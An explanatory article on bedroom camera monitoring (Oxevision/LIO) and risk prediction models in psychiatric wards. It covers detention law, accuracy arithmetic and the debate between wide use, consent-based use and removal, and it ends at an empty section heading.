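# AI risk prediction and monitoring in psychiatric wards: self-harm, violence, detention and consent

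## Psychiatric wards, detention and the AI tools used there

Psychiatric wards are hospital wards for people whose mental illness has become too severe to treat safely at home. Many patients are held under legal orders and may not leave. Staff have to treat patients and also stop them from harming themselves or each other, and since the late 2010s some hospitals have used software to help prevent harm. One kind analyses video from a camera in the patient's bedroom, estimates pulse and breathing, and alerts staff to certain movements. Another uses medical records to estimate how likely a patient is to self-harm, attack someone or be detained again. People commonly call both kinds artificial intelligence (AI), which in this field can mean anything from a short statistical formula to a large neural network.

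Much of the experience with bedroom cameras comes from England, where hospitals have used one system, Oxevision, since 2017. Former patients and bereaved families have campaigned against it, and a public inquiry into deaths in Essex took evidence about it in 2025 and 2026.

### Who is on a ward, and who may leave

An acute ward takes people in a crisis, for example someone who is suicidal, manic or losing touch with reality, and aims to stabilise them and send them home. A psychiatric intensive care unit is a smaller locked ward for patients whom acute-ward staff cannot keep safe. Forensic wards are secure wards for people who arrive through the criminal courts or from prison. In England, according to AWP's *The Mental Health Act (1983)*, a guide from a National Health Service (NHS) trust, a court can remand a defendant to hospital for a report or for treatment, or order hospital admission.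 (Trusts are the public bodies that run NHS hospitals.)

A detained patient is a person held in a psychiatric hospital under mental health law, whether or not they agree to be there. An informal patient is in the same kind of hospital without a detention order and is legally free to leave. Legal status is a poor guide to how ill someone is. A detained patient may still have the capacity to make particular decisions, including whether to accept a camera in the bedroom.

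The *Mental Health Act 1983* sets the rules for detention in England. Section 2 permits detention for assessment for up to 28 days if a person has a mental disorder "of a nature or degree" that warrants detention in hospital for at least a limited period, and ought to be detained for their own health or safety or to protect other people. Two doctors must each state in writing that both conditions are met. Section 3 permits detention for treatment, and clinicians can renew this detention. Detention must end once the patient's responsible clinician decides that the criteria no longer apply, and a patient who then stays on the ward becomes an informal patient.

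NHS England's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2025-26* recorded 56,461 new detentions that year, up 7.1% on the year before. The true total is probably higher because some hospitals sent incomplete data or none, and changes in data quality also make the trend less certain. At the end of March 2026, hospitals held 16,163 detained patients, according to NHS England's *Mental Health Services Monthly Statistics, Performance March 2026* (2026). NHS Providers' *Trusts tackling inequalities* (2025) reported a 2024-25 detention rate of 262.4 per 100,000 for Black or Black British people and 65.8 for white people, so any model trained on ward records learns from a population in which Black people are overrepresented.

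The *Mental Health Act 2025* tightens the grounds for detention, but the new grounds are not yet in force. Doctors would have to find that "serious harm may be caused" without detention, and that the "nature, degree and likelihood" of the harm justify detention. The legal test would then expressly include a forecast of harm, which risk prediction models are meant to provide. A few other parts of the Act began in February 2026, but by mid-2026 Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, a legal reference page, still had no timetable for the rest. The UK government's *Mental Health Bill Implementation Policy Paper* had given 2027/28 as the provisional date for the detention criteria.

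Informal patients are not always free to leave. According to the NHS's *Mental Health Act* page, certain nurses can stop a patient who is already in hospital from leaving for up to 6 hours, and a doctor can do so for up to 72 hours while colleagues assess whether to detain them. Of the 52,731 new detentions in NHS England's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2024-25*, 11,353, or about a fifth, came after the person was already in hospital. Some people also agree to admission under pressure. *Digital Technologies and Coercion in Psychiatry* (2021), by the psychiatrist Nathaniel Morris, cites a British survey from 1990 in which 183 of 412 people with a history of voluntary admission did not believe it had been genuinely voluntary, and a 2005 survey in England in which 61 of 128 voluntary patients reported high levels of perceived coercion. A patient's legal status is therefore a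 poor guide to whether they feel able to refuse something on the ward.

In the United States, state law governs detention, and the usual grounds are danger to oneself or others, or "grave disability", which roughly means being unable to meet one's basic needs. A clinician can typically hold someone in an emergency for a short time, often 72 hours. Keeping the person longer generally requires a civil commitment hearing before a judge or other court official. In England, by contrast, two medical recommendations can support 28 days of detention without a prior hearing. American courts have disagreed about remote hearings. A federal appeals court accepted commitment by video link in 1995, while Florida's Supreme Court held in 2017 that people have a right to have a judicial officer physically present unless they agree otherwise. What staff learn on the ward can be used in these hearings. In one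 of Morris's composite cases, a psychiatrist testifies about things a patient did while alone in a hospital room, presumably known only from a camera.

### Observation, seclusion and restraint

Harm on psychiatric wards is common enough to explain much of the vigilance there. *How Inpatient Psychiatric Units Can Be Both Safe and Therapeutic* (Edwards and Morris, 2024) cites a pooled international estimate of 147 suicides per 100,000 inpatient-years (one inpatient-year is one bed occupied for a year). It also cites a review of 35 studies from high-income countries, in which about 17% of some 24,000 patients committed at least one act of physical violence. Staff are often the victims. Across American surveys, between 25% and 85% of respondents working in psychiatric hospitals had experienced physical aggression in the previous year, though the width of that range reflects differences between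 the surveys as much as conditions on the wards.

The everyday safeguard is observation, in which staff check on a patient at set intervals or continuously. During these checks, staff are meant to talk to the patient as well as confirm that they are alive and safe. *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, a patient leaflet from the NHS trust Oxford Health, gives the minimum as once an hour, day and night. Staff check more often on patients they think are at higher risk, or stay within sight or arm's reach. On a ward of 20 people, hourly checks alone come to 480 a day, and continuous observation of one patient occupies a member of staff around the clock. On a ward short of nurses, this work takes staff away from running activities or sitting with someone who is upset. Checks at night also wake patients, and Oxford Health's procedure for its first camera pilot acknowledged that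 observation could disturb sleep and harm the relationship between patients and staff.

When observation is not enough, staff may use restraint, which includes physically holding a patient, or seclusion, which means confining a patient alone in a room to contain a risk to others. They may also give medication over the patient's objection. In English practice, the term "restrictive practice" covers anything that limits a patient's freedom, including constant watching. People disagree about whether it covers bedroom cameras.

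Edwards and Morris call the pressure towards barer and more controlled wards the "safety funnel". After a patient comes to harm, the hospital can face a lawsuit from the family, a fine or the loss of its accreditation. Nobody sues over the slow loss of privacy or comfort, which is also much harder to measure. The easiest response to an incident is therefore to take whatever played a part in it away from everyone. If one patient assaults another with exercise equipment, the hospital removes all the exercise equipment, even though other patients relied on it to stay well. Over many years, such decisions produce units with bolted-down beds and few personal belongings, and some of these units look more like jails than hospitals. Edwards and Morris include video surveillance among the measures that security and legal worries have brought to wards around the world. Their essay relies on examples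 and does not measure how much of the change litigation caused.

### How a bedroom camera produces a reading or an alert

Vision-based monitoring combines a bedroom camera with software that estimates pulse and breathing and raises alerts about movement. Oxevision is the most widely used system in England. Its maker, Oxehealth, renamed both itself and the product LIO in 2025, but most people still use the old name.

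The unit in the bedroom holds an infrared camera and two infrared lamps, so it works in the dark. A nurse who wants a reading opens the view of the room on a screen and gets clear video for 15 seconds. Software of this kind generally measures the pulse by tracking tiny changes in the light that skin reflects as blood moves through it with each heartbeat, and the breathing rate by tracking the rise and fall of the chest. If staff cannot get the information in 15 seconds, they have to check in person.

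Alerts work differently, because the software raises them without anyone asking. At Oxford Health it notifies staff in these situations:

- the patient has been in the bathroom a long time;
- someone else has come into the room while the patient is there;
- the patient has stood or sat close to the main door for a long time;
- the patient has left the room at night.

Staff can then open a 15-second view, this time blurred. These alerts show where a person is, how long they have been there, or that a second person is present. None of them directly identifies self-harm or assault, so staff still have to find out the reason for the alert.

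The monitor shows staff no video between readings and alerts, so the trust tells patients that the system is "not a constant video feed like CCTV". That accurately describes what nurses see, but the camera runs continuously while the system is on, and the hospital stores clear video on site for 24 hours before deleting it. Only authorised people may look at that footage, and only to investigate a serious safety concern when there is no alternative. The data that the hospital keeps for longer is blurred, and the system records no sound. Management also instructs staff to limit themselves to two consecutive views per occurrence.

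Trusts also differ on whether checking a patient on camera counts as an observation. Oxford Health tells patients that staff can either come to the bedroom or check on them through the camera. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), written by lawyers to the public inquiry into the Essex deaths, describes stricter procedures at two London trusts. North East London described Oxevision as a "safety net" between the required checks, and East London told staff that it does not replace ordinary observation. The same product can therefore add to human contact on one ward and replace some of it on another, which matters when comparing results between hospitals.

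The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services in England, describes newer systems that use radar and show staff a stick figure or a dot. Its *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, updated in August 2025, also describes sleep-monitoring versions that some trusts are trialling on a small scale.

### How a risk prediction model produces a score

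A risk prediction model estimates from data how likely a patient is to have a given outcome in a given period, such as a violent incident in the next 24 hours. Its developers start with the records of past patients, which include age, diagnoses, medication, earlier admissions and incidents, and sometimes the text of nurses' notes. They pair each record with what happened next. A training algorithm then adjusts the weight of each item so that the model's scores separate, as well as possible, the patients who had the outcome from those who did not. The developers then test the model on patients whose records were not used in training, because a model looks more accurate on the data it was trained on.

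For a new patient the model produces a score, usually a probability. If it is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% will have the outcome. The hospital must pick a threshold above which the software flags the patient. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will have the outcome, but also flags more of those who won't. The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged patients, so choosing it is partly a moral decision.

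Staff can respond to a flag with support or coercion. The Veterans Health Administration, the American hospital system for former soldiers, flags high suicide risk in patients' electronic records. In a 2015 study that Morris cites, 180 of 200 veterans with such a flag had a written safety plan. In a survey conducted in 2018 and 2019, 68 mental health clinicians considered a hypothetical patient with a suicide flag and an explanation of why it had appeared. Nearly half would have required the patient to go to an emergency department or an inpatient unit because of the flag. Both studies concern flags from any source, but a model's flags reach the same clinicians on the same screen.

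The records show what staff wrote down after they had already acted, a weakness that more computing power does not fix. If nurses see that a patient is close to self-harm and prevent it by sitting with them all night, the patient appears in the training data as someone who was safe.

Wearable sensors and language models are also coming into use. The sensors, usually worn on the wrist, measure movement, heart rate or sweating, and researchers look for patterns that come before aggression or follow a bad night's sleep. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can search years of clinical notes for earlier incidents or warning signs. They can also draft notes from a recorded conversation or summarise a shift. If nobody corrects an error in a draft, it can become part of the records used to train risk models.

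### Four measures of accuracy

In an invented example, a model scores 100 patients for their risk of violence during their stay, and 20 of them later commit a violent act. That rate is close to the 17% in the international review.

| | Later violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 64 | 69 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

- **Base rate** is how often the outcome occurs in the group: 20 of 100, or 20%.
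- **Sensitivity** is the share of people who have the outcome whom the tool flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people who do not have the outcome whom the tool leaves unflagged: 64 of 80, or 80%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome: 15 of 31, or 48%.

The share of flags that are correct matters most for a flagged patient, and it depends heavily on the base rate. Suicide is much rarer, at a pooled rate of 147 per 100,000 inpatient-years. If each inpatient-year is treated as one patient, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag about 110 people among 100,000 patients and wrongly flag nearly 20,000, so roughly one flag in 180 would be right.

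### How widely hospitals use these tools

Reasonable counts exist only for the cameras, and mostly for England. Contactless monitoring has been widespread there since at least 2018, according to the CQC. In October 2025 the Lampard Inquiry heard that half of NHS trusts used Oxevision, according to BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*. A Press Association report a year later, Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, said that half of England's mental health trusts had used the system at some point. Williamson (2026), in *'Creepy' Bedroom Surveillance Tech a 'Clear Legal Risk' for NHS Trusts*, put current use at around 40% in June. That article is openly critical of the technology, but its estimate is consistent with the others if some trusts have stopped using the system.

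Percentages hide large differences in how trusts use the camera monitoring system, as the four trusts in the Lampard Inquiry paper show. Oxford Health began with six rooms on one men's ward in 2017 and by mid-2026 had the system in 25 of its 26 mental health wards, counting an eating disorder ward due for installation that June. East London has it on 13 wards, only in seclusion areas. North East London put it in bedrooms on 13 wards between March 2023 and the first half of 2024. The trust's review, completed in July 2025, recommended removing it from bedrooms. The trust has since ended its use on most wards, but the cameras stay on by default in seclusion rooms and in the suites where police bring people for urgent assessment. South London and Maudsley used it in one seclusion room and in a unit housing a single patient, and stopped in 2022 because both placements ended. That trust identified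 no problems with the system, so its decision to stop is weak evidence against it.

There seems to be no comparable count for other countries, or for risk prediction models anywhere. A hospital can build a model from its own records and run it in its own software, without a purchase that outsiders could track. As of 2023, no regulator, including the US Food and Drug Administration, had approved an AI system specifically for psychiatric wards, which suggests that most prediction on wards was still research or in-house work. Wearables were at a similar stage. Language models have since spread quickly through health care, but national figures do not show how many psychiatric wards use them.

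## Three views on whether the tools belong on wards

There are roughly three positions in the public argument about these tools. LIO, some hospital trusts and some researchers want wards to use them widely as safety aids. Others would allow them only when the patient consents and there is a reason specific to that patient, and NHS England has moved toward this position. Former patients, bereaved families and some disability-rights writers want hospitals to remove them. Most of the argument concerns bedroom cameras, probably because patients can see a camera on the wall but may never learn that software has scored their records.

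### Wide use, as a safety aid

Supporters of wide use first argue that a camera can check a patient's breathing at night without waking them. Without one, a nurse may have to open the door, turn on a light or shine a torch, and watch for the chest to rise. Laura Cozens, a mental health nurse who is head of patient safety and quality at LIO, described this routine to the Lampard Inquiry (2025). Checks every 15 minutes can wake a patient four times an hour, which Cozens said was "not therapeutic". She said cameras would suit only certain patients, and that the patient, the clinical team and the hospital should agree to their use.

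The guidance *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022), written for a national forum of mental health nurse directors, notes that ordinary care also intrudes on privacy. Staff make routine checks, and during closer observation they may keep the bedroom door open the whole time. A 15-second view on a screen could be less intrusive than an open door.

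Another reason is physical health. Psychiatric patients get ordinary illnesses too, some take sedating medication, and staff need to watch anyone in seclusion closely. Taking a pulse by hand means touching the patient, and if the patient is frightened or angry, that can start a struggle in which the patient or staff member gets hurt. The camera needs no contact. Zephan Trent, an executive at the Essex trust whose patients' deaths the Lampard Inquiry is investigating, told the inquiry in 2025 that the system's trend reports had helped staff identify sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. However, the software reports a pulse only between 50 and 130 beats a minute and breathing only between 8 and 39 breaths a minute. Cozens agreed that worrying readings generally fall outside those ranges, but added that this depends on the patient.

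A patient whom staff check four times an hour is still alone for most of that hour. Odunlade and colleagues argue that even an expert risk assessment cannot cover the time between checks, because some patients have compulsions that they cannot predict or do not want to talk about. An alert does not depend on anyone having predicted what the patient would do. Cozens said that a hospital had written to her the week before about three attempts at self-harm in a fortnight that staff might otherwise have missed. She also said that at another organisation, Oxevision had supported staff in 1,774 incidents over 26 months in which patients could otherwise have come to serious harm.

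That works out at about 68 incidents a month. This is a count of occasions when staff responded with the system's help. It cannot show how many injuries the system prevented, because nobody knows what staff would have noticed without it. Counsel to the inquiry said he might question Trent about the basis for data of this type. In written evidence, LIO made broader claims, including fewer falls, assaults and restraints, which would protect staff as well as patients. The company also cited interim findings, from research it called independent, that the vast majority of patients who had experienced the system felt as safe or safer with it. It acknowledged that most of the research consists of hospitals evaluating their own services.

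Cozens denied that the product is a way to cut staff. She said that installing it does not lower a ward's minimum number of staff per shift, and that the savings come from avoided harm. If an alert brings a nurse to an elderly patient who is about to fall, no staff member has to go with the patient to a general hospital, and the ward does not have to pay someone to cover for them. Nurses also fill in fewer incident forms and have more time for patients.

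The argument for risk prediction models is that people predict badly without them. Clinicians forecast harm whenever they decide how often to check on a patient, allow someone out for an afternoon or sign detention papers. Without the software, they would still make these forecasts using their own judgement, which hospitals seldom test for accuracy. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by the psychologist William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in predicting health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies. The studies range well beyond psychiatry, so they are a reason to take formulas seriously but not evidence that any particular ward tool works.

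Odunlade and colleagues argue that every bedroom should have a camera because, if patients can choose, some of those at greatest risk will switch the system off. They also consider it hazardous to have cameras on in only some rooms, since staff changing shift may not realise that a room has no monitoring, or may leave it off when a new patient moves in. Odunlade and colleagues also appeal to fairness, because general hospitals routinely monitor their patients electronically and psychiatric hospitals had nothing comparable. To show the need, they cite national incident reports for 2019/20, in which unexpected events caused one death per 2,700 occupied bed days in mental health hospitals and one per 26,000 in general hospitals. The psychiatric figure is hard to interpret. It represents 2,469 deaths in England in a single year, while the same guidance reports 1,109 inpatient suicides in the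 whole UK between 2009 and 2019, so most of those deaths must have had other causes.

Supporters disagree about how far cameras may replace nurses' checks. Cozens thought remote checks at night could be appropriate, whereas Trent said the Essex trust's policies do not allow remote observation at all. Cozens accepted that evidence from inquests suggested staff there were doing some checks remotely anyway. She did not think it was for LIO to decide what counts as unsafe use, and compared the company to a maker of blood pressure machines, which does not audit wards. When counsel asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered "Possibly, yes", Hits Radio reported. She also accepted that the platform might not suit everyone.

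### Use for individual patients, with consent

The middle position is that the system does not suit everyone, so someone has to decide whom it suits. Rethink Mental Illness states this position clearly in *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), which the charity wrote after meeting both campaigners and the company. Like LIO, the charity starts from night-time checks. It accepts that some people might prefer a camera to a torch, but it objects to giving every patient the same thing.

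A camera can help one patient sleep through the night for the first time in weeks and distress another who is in hospital because they believe somebody is secretly watching them. Rethink Mental Illness worried in particular about people with psychosis, paranoia or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and people who have lived through trauma. It also named trans people, and people whose religion forbids someone of a different gender to observe them. If a hospital switches on every camera by default, staff find out who is vulnerable only after the harm has begun, if they find out at all.

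The charity therefore wanted staff to obtain consent specifically for the camera and to ask for it again regularly. Staff would first have to explain what happens to patients' data, including any video, in a form patients can follow, such as an easy-read leaflet or a video explanation. Patients could withdraw consent at any time. For someone who lacks capacity, staff would have to show that monitoring serves the patient's best interests, use it for the shortest possible time and ask the family and carers for their views.

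Another argument for the cameras is that they may sometimes be the least restrictive option. Stop Oxevision, which now wants them removed, accepted this in an early open letter to NHS England and the mental health trusts. A patient who has a member of staff within arm's reach all day could reasonably prefer a camera. But the argument applies only to patients who would otherwise face something more restrictive. Someone who needs only an hourly check gains much less from a camera that runs all day, and the group objected in its letter that hospitals fitted the system in every bedroom without assessing patients individually.

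This position also holds that technology must add to human care. Rethink Mental Illness feared that short-staffed hospitals would use cameras to "short-circuit" the personal attention that patients need. The nurse directors agree on this point. Odunlade and colleagues wrote that such systems "cannot and should not replace positive and therapeutic engagement", and they told staff who suspect self-harm to go to the patient without checking the screen first. They also recommended that wards train at least 85% of their staff before switching the system on.

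A failed trial of the system at Camden and Islington, a London trust, prompted that guidance. The trust tried it on a 12-bed women's ward during the pandemic. Some patients objected strongly, one complaint reached the press, and the trust admitted that the patients' concerns were valid and that it had paid too little attention to privacy in the only private space these women had. The group that then wrote the national guidance included one representative of patients, one of carers, and Oxehealth's UK managing director, although it left company representatives out of some sensitive discussions.

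The nurse directors described two models of consent and recommended neither, so they did not adopt the charity's position. Under "implicit consent", the hospital includes every patient on admission, and if a patient objects, the responsible clinician decides whether to switch the system off. Under "explicit consent", patients choose whether to opt in. Most hospitals with the system used some version of the implicit model, which is hard to call consent because the clinician can overrule a patient who says no. The nurse directors belong in this camp because they put human care first, but on patient choice they lean towards wide use.

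NHS England wrote to trusts about Oxevision in 2023, then followed up with them and referred ten to the CQC, according to Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), which gives the campaign's own research much of the credit. NHS England then issued national principles on digital technology in mental health wards. Rethink Mental Illness welcomed them as a framework that respects human rights and ensures patients' full consent. In February 2025 the charity said that hospitals should pause their use of Oxevision until they could show that they were following the principles in practice. This would not abolish the system, since a hospital that met the standard could start using it again, but it would put the burden of proof on the hospital rather than on the patient who objects.

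Some trusts have moved the same way. After an ombudsman upheld a patient's complaint in 2026, the Essex trust began leaving the system off unless a patient gives informed consent, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026).

The nurse directors' worry about mixed wards remains the main practical objection to patient-by-patient use. Part of that worry may come from the product's design. Cozens told the inquiry in October 2025 that staff could switch off monitoring in a single room, but that the warning settings applied to the whole ward. LIO planned to let hospitals adjust these settings for each patient on a new platform due in 2026. Even with better software, a very ill patient may refuse something that would have protected them. People who hold this position accept that risk for patients who have capacity.

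Consent is also easier to apply to cameras than to risk scores, because a nurse can turn off a single camera if a patient refuses it. A risk score requires nothing new from patients, so they can't refuse it unless somebody tells them about it. So far, people arguing for consent have said much less about risk scores than about cameras.

### Removal

Supporters of removal oppose even careful, consensual use. Stop Oxevision, a campaign by people who have been psychiatric inpatients and have experience of camera monitoring, has led this side of the argument. The campaigners built their case from hundreds of freedom of information requests to hospital trusts. In October 2026 they published a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of unpaid work since June 2023, giving the fee as "immense". Their representative, Hat Porter, told the inquiry that reading distressing material about suicide had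 taken a heavy toll, and that they carried on because nobody else was doing the work.

The campaign drew on an earlier dispute. A scheme called Serenity Integrated Mentoring had placed police officers inside mental health teams, and patients had organised against it because they considered it coercive. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that helps new products and methods to spread, had supported that scheme and later supported Oxevision. The campaigners believed the NHS had repeated its mistake by promoting an intervention before anyone had properly examined its legality or risks. They initially asked hospitals to halt the rollout while an independent review took place. By October 2026 they were arguing that video surveillance has no place in safe or lawful care.

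Opponents' central claim is that being watched is a harm in itself, even if every member of staff behaves perfectly. During an ordinary check the patient hears a knock and sees who has come in, but with a camera they cannot know whether anyone is looking, or who. The campaign Stop Oxevision quoted a policy from one trust in the north of England, under which staff who see that a patient is undressed or masturbating should record the patient's position and try again later. The policy did not mention telling the patient. Patients may also be seen at prayer, and the campaign found only two trusts whose equality assessments had identified such risks.

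How often staff view patients also matters. LIO's usage report to the Essex trust for July 2024 listed 17,550 attempts to take vital signs on one ward, more than 560 a day. Each attempt opened a clear view of the room, and fewer than half (7,884) produced a reading. Cozens said it was hard to explain the difference without knowing the ward and its patients. She also confirmed that staff did not have to log in to open a clear view on a tablet, although hospitals had been able to require a login since early 2025.

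The campaigners also argue that a camera in the bedroom can feed paranoia, because staff can no longer truthfully tell a frightened patient that there is no camera. They say it can also repeat past abuse for someone whose abuser filmed or spied on them. Stop Oxevision has spoken to people who spent whole admissions sleeping on the bathroom floor, in communal areas or in the garden to get away from the camera. The mother of Sophie Alderman, a patient who died in 2022, told the inquiry that monitoring had contributed to her daughter's paranoia. These accounts show that the harm can be severe, but not how common it is. They seem to conflict with LIO's interim finding that most patients felt as safe or safer, but both could be true if a minority suffer badly.

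Campaigners also argue that the camera replaces care, regardless of policy. Their open letter cites an economic assessment in which the system saved money by reducing the need for extra staff to observe patients one-to-one, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance that it is not about staffing. The letter also quotes the company's claim that the system can stop staff from falsifying observation records. The campaigners answer that hospitals should deal with staff who skip checks, and that filming patients punishes the wrong people. They were also alarmed by a story the company itself published, in which staff delayed going to a patient who had self-harmed because the video suggested no immediate danger.

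The campaigners doubt that the camera's real purpose is to take a pulse, because hospitals still carry out full physical checks in person. They suspect that the vital signs function mainly helps LIO by allowing the product to qualify as a medical device and letting the company market it as something other than CCTV.

Stop Oxevision also objects to coercion, describing the market for the product as "a captive population". People on locked wards get used to having no say, and the campaigners argue that hospitals mistake their silence for agreement. Hospitals can also save footage, and the police may want it, so a patient's behaviour during a crisis could become evidence in a criminal case. The campaign opposes CCTV and body-worn cameras on wards for the same reasons, so a better-designed product from another company would not satisfy it.

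The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a user-led mental health group, is separate from the campaign but supports it. In *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech*, published in September 2026, it called on the NHS to stop using Oxevision immediately in all settings. NSUN sees the cameras as an example of a wider error, in which the health service buys a commercial product and neglects the true causes of what people call the mental health crisis.

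In December 2025 Stop Oxevision's barrister asked the Lampard Inquiry to recommend that the Essex trust stop using the cameras in bedrooms on adult, older adult and children's wards. The suspension would start within three months and last until the inquiry publishes its final report. Lawyers for bereaved families supported the request, as did INQUEST, a charity that works with families after deaths in state care. In October 2026 Peter Mant, a barrister for more than 70 families, asked for suspension across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, which summarised a Guardian report. Mant argued that staff had relied on remote monitoring instead of visiting patients. The inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, had said that she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according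 to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026).

Some critics reject risk scoring as well as cameras, but their reasons differ. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, told clinicians in 2022 not to use risk assessment tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, and to ask what each person needs instead. It objected that the tools predict badly, so the objection would not apply to a sufficiently accurate tool.

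It would not answer disability-rights writers who reject involuntary detention altogether. They rely on the United Nations *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2006), particularly Article 14, under which a disability can never justify taking away someone's liberty. In 2015 guidelines, the UN committee that oversees the convention concluded that states may not detain people with mental health conditions on the ground that they are dangerous to themselves or others. The committee regards this as discrimination against people with a diagnosis, because the law generally does not lock up other people for what they might do. This is so even when there are good statistical grounds to expect violence from them, as there are for drunk young men. Tina Minkowitz, an American lawyer who took part in drafting the convention, argued in 2010 that countries must abolish their mental health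 detention laws to comply with it.

On this view, a perfect risk model would make matters worse, because it would make a discriminatory practice look scientific. Many lawyers and psychiatrists disagree. So does another UN body, the Human Rights Committee, which oversees a different treaty. It accepted in 2014 that states may detain someone to prevent serious harm, as a last resort and for the shortest appropriate time. Opponents of abolition worry about what would happen to a person in a severe psychotic episode who refuses all help and is about to die. Abolitionists answer that such a person needs support in making decisions and a crisis service good enough to accept.

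### Where the three views part

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence could in principle settle them:

- whether self-harm, falls and assaults happen less often on monitored wards than they otherwise would;
- whether staff visit patients less once they can look at a screen, whatever the hospital's policy requires;
- how many patients the cameras distress, how badly, and whether staff can tell beforehand who those patients will be;
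- whether a ward can safely leave the system on in some rooms and off in others;
- whether risk models predict harm better than staff do, and what happens to the patients they flag wrongly.

Evidence on whether the cameras reduce harm would matter more to some people than to others. If they had no effect, the case for wide use would lose its main support. Proof that they prevent many injuries would put Rethink Mental Illness under pressure to explain why patients should be able to decline them. It would be less likely to persuade people who think constant watching is degrading, just as few people would accept cameras in their own bedrooms to prevent falls.

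Other disagreements are about values, such as whether the power to detain a person includes the power to watch them. Camden and Islington reported that some of its staff saw the camera as a form of observation, which wards carry out without asking for consent. If that is right, a patient has no more right to refuse the camera than to refuse the hourly check. But if filming is something new, it needs its own justification, and a detained patient who has capacity has a much stronger claim to refuse it.

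People also disagree about who should carry the risk while the evidence is incomplete. If the cameras are switched off, a patient whom an alert would have saved could die, but leaving them on could make other patients more ill. Odunlade and colleagues left that choice to each hospital, Rethink Mental Illness wanted a pause until hospitals could show they met the national standard, and the campaigners want the cameras off now. The dispute over risk scores also involves a more basic question about whether a forecast, however accurate, can ever be a good enough reason to lock someone up.

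## Predicting self-harm and suicide among inpatients

Self-harm is common on psychiatric wards and suicide is rare, so software that gives useful warnings of self-harm may be nearly useless for predicting suicide. Studies sometimes combine the two into a single outcome, which hides this difference.

### How often patients self-harm or die by suicide

*Patient characteristics and behaviours associated with self-harm and attempted suicide* (2012) examined the case notes of 522 patients on acute wards. In the first two weeks after admission, 10% self-harmed and 4% attempted suicide, so 15% is a reasonable assumption for the rate of self-harm over a whole stay on an ordinary acute ward. Rates can be far higher on specialised wards. *Self-harm on a closed psychiatric ward* (Kool and Jaspers, 2022) recorded self-harm by 20 of 27 patients over about 16 months on a closed Dutch ward for intensive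 treatment.

The best British figures on suicide come from the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide, Homicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH), a research programme at the University of Manchester. NCISH's *Annual report 2026* (2026) estimated that 66 inpatients died by suicide in the UK in 2023, or 5.0 per 10,000 admissions. Another 205 people died by suicide within three months of leaving hospital, or 16.0 per 10,000 discharges, and the risk was highest in the first week or two. Together, these rates come to about 21 per 10,000, or 0.2%.

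Of the inpatients who died between 2013 and 2023, 41% died on the ward and 49% died after leaving it with staff agreement, for example on approved leave. Most of the others had left without agreement or had not come back. Software that only covers a patient's time on the ward could not have warned staff about most of these deaths. But the share who died on the ward rose from 36% in 2013-2016 to 47% in 2020-2023.

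American figures also show that a single hospital can learn little about inpatient suicide from its own records. A Pennsylvania study, summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Suicide and attempted suicide within inpatient psychiatric units* (2026), found 143 serious suicide-related events on the units of 50 facilities between 2016 and 2025, an average of fewer than three per facility. To build or check a suicide model, researchers have to pool records from many hospitals or many years, even though care differs between hospitals and changes over time.

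### What a flag means to a nurse

The positive predictive value follows from the other three measures. Correct flags, as a share of all patients, are sensitivity × base rate. Wrong flags are (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). So:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. For suicide, with a base rate of 0.2%, its positive predictive value is 0.0012 ÷ (0.0012 + 0.0998), or about 1.2%. For self-harm, with a base rate of 15%, it is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.085), or about 51%. The table gives the same results for 10,000 patients.

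| | Suicide during the stay or within three months | Self-harm during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.2% | 15% |
| Patients who have the outcome | 20 | 1,500 |
| Correctly flagged | 12 | 900 |
| Missed | 8 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 998 | 850 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.2% | 51% |

On a ward of 20 patients, the suicide risk list would usually have two names on it. About one in 84 people listed would go on to die by suicide, so the ward would have to replace all its patients about 42 times, on average, for one such person to appear on the list. Nurses would have no way of telling which person it was. The list would also have missed eight of the 20 people who died by suicide.

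The self-harm list would have three or four names, and about half of those patients would go on to self-harm. A nurse with a spare hour could reasonably use it to decide whom to sit with first. But it would typically miss one patient who was going to self-harm, so the nurse could not safely ignore everyone else. The list might also be mostly patients the nurse was already worried about.

Detecting more of the suicides would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if a model flagged every patient who later died by suicide, with the same specificity, only about 2% of its flags would be correct, because the false flags come from the 99.8% of patients who survive. For half its flags to be correct at 60% sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 830 survivors.

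### What the studies have found

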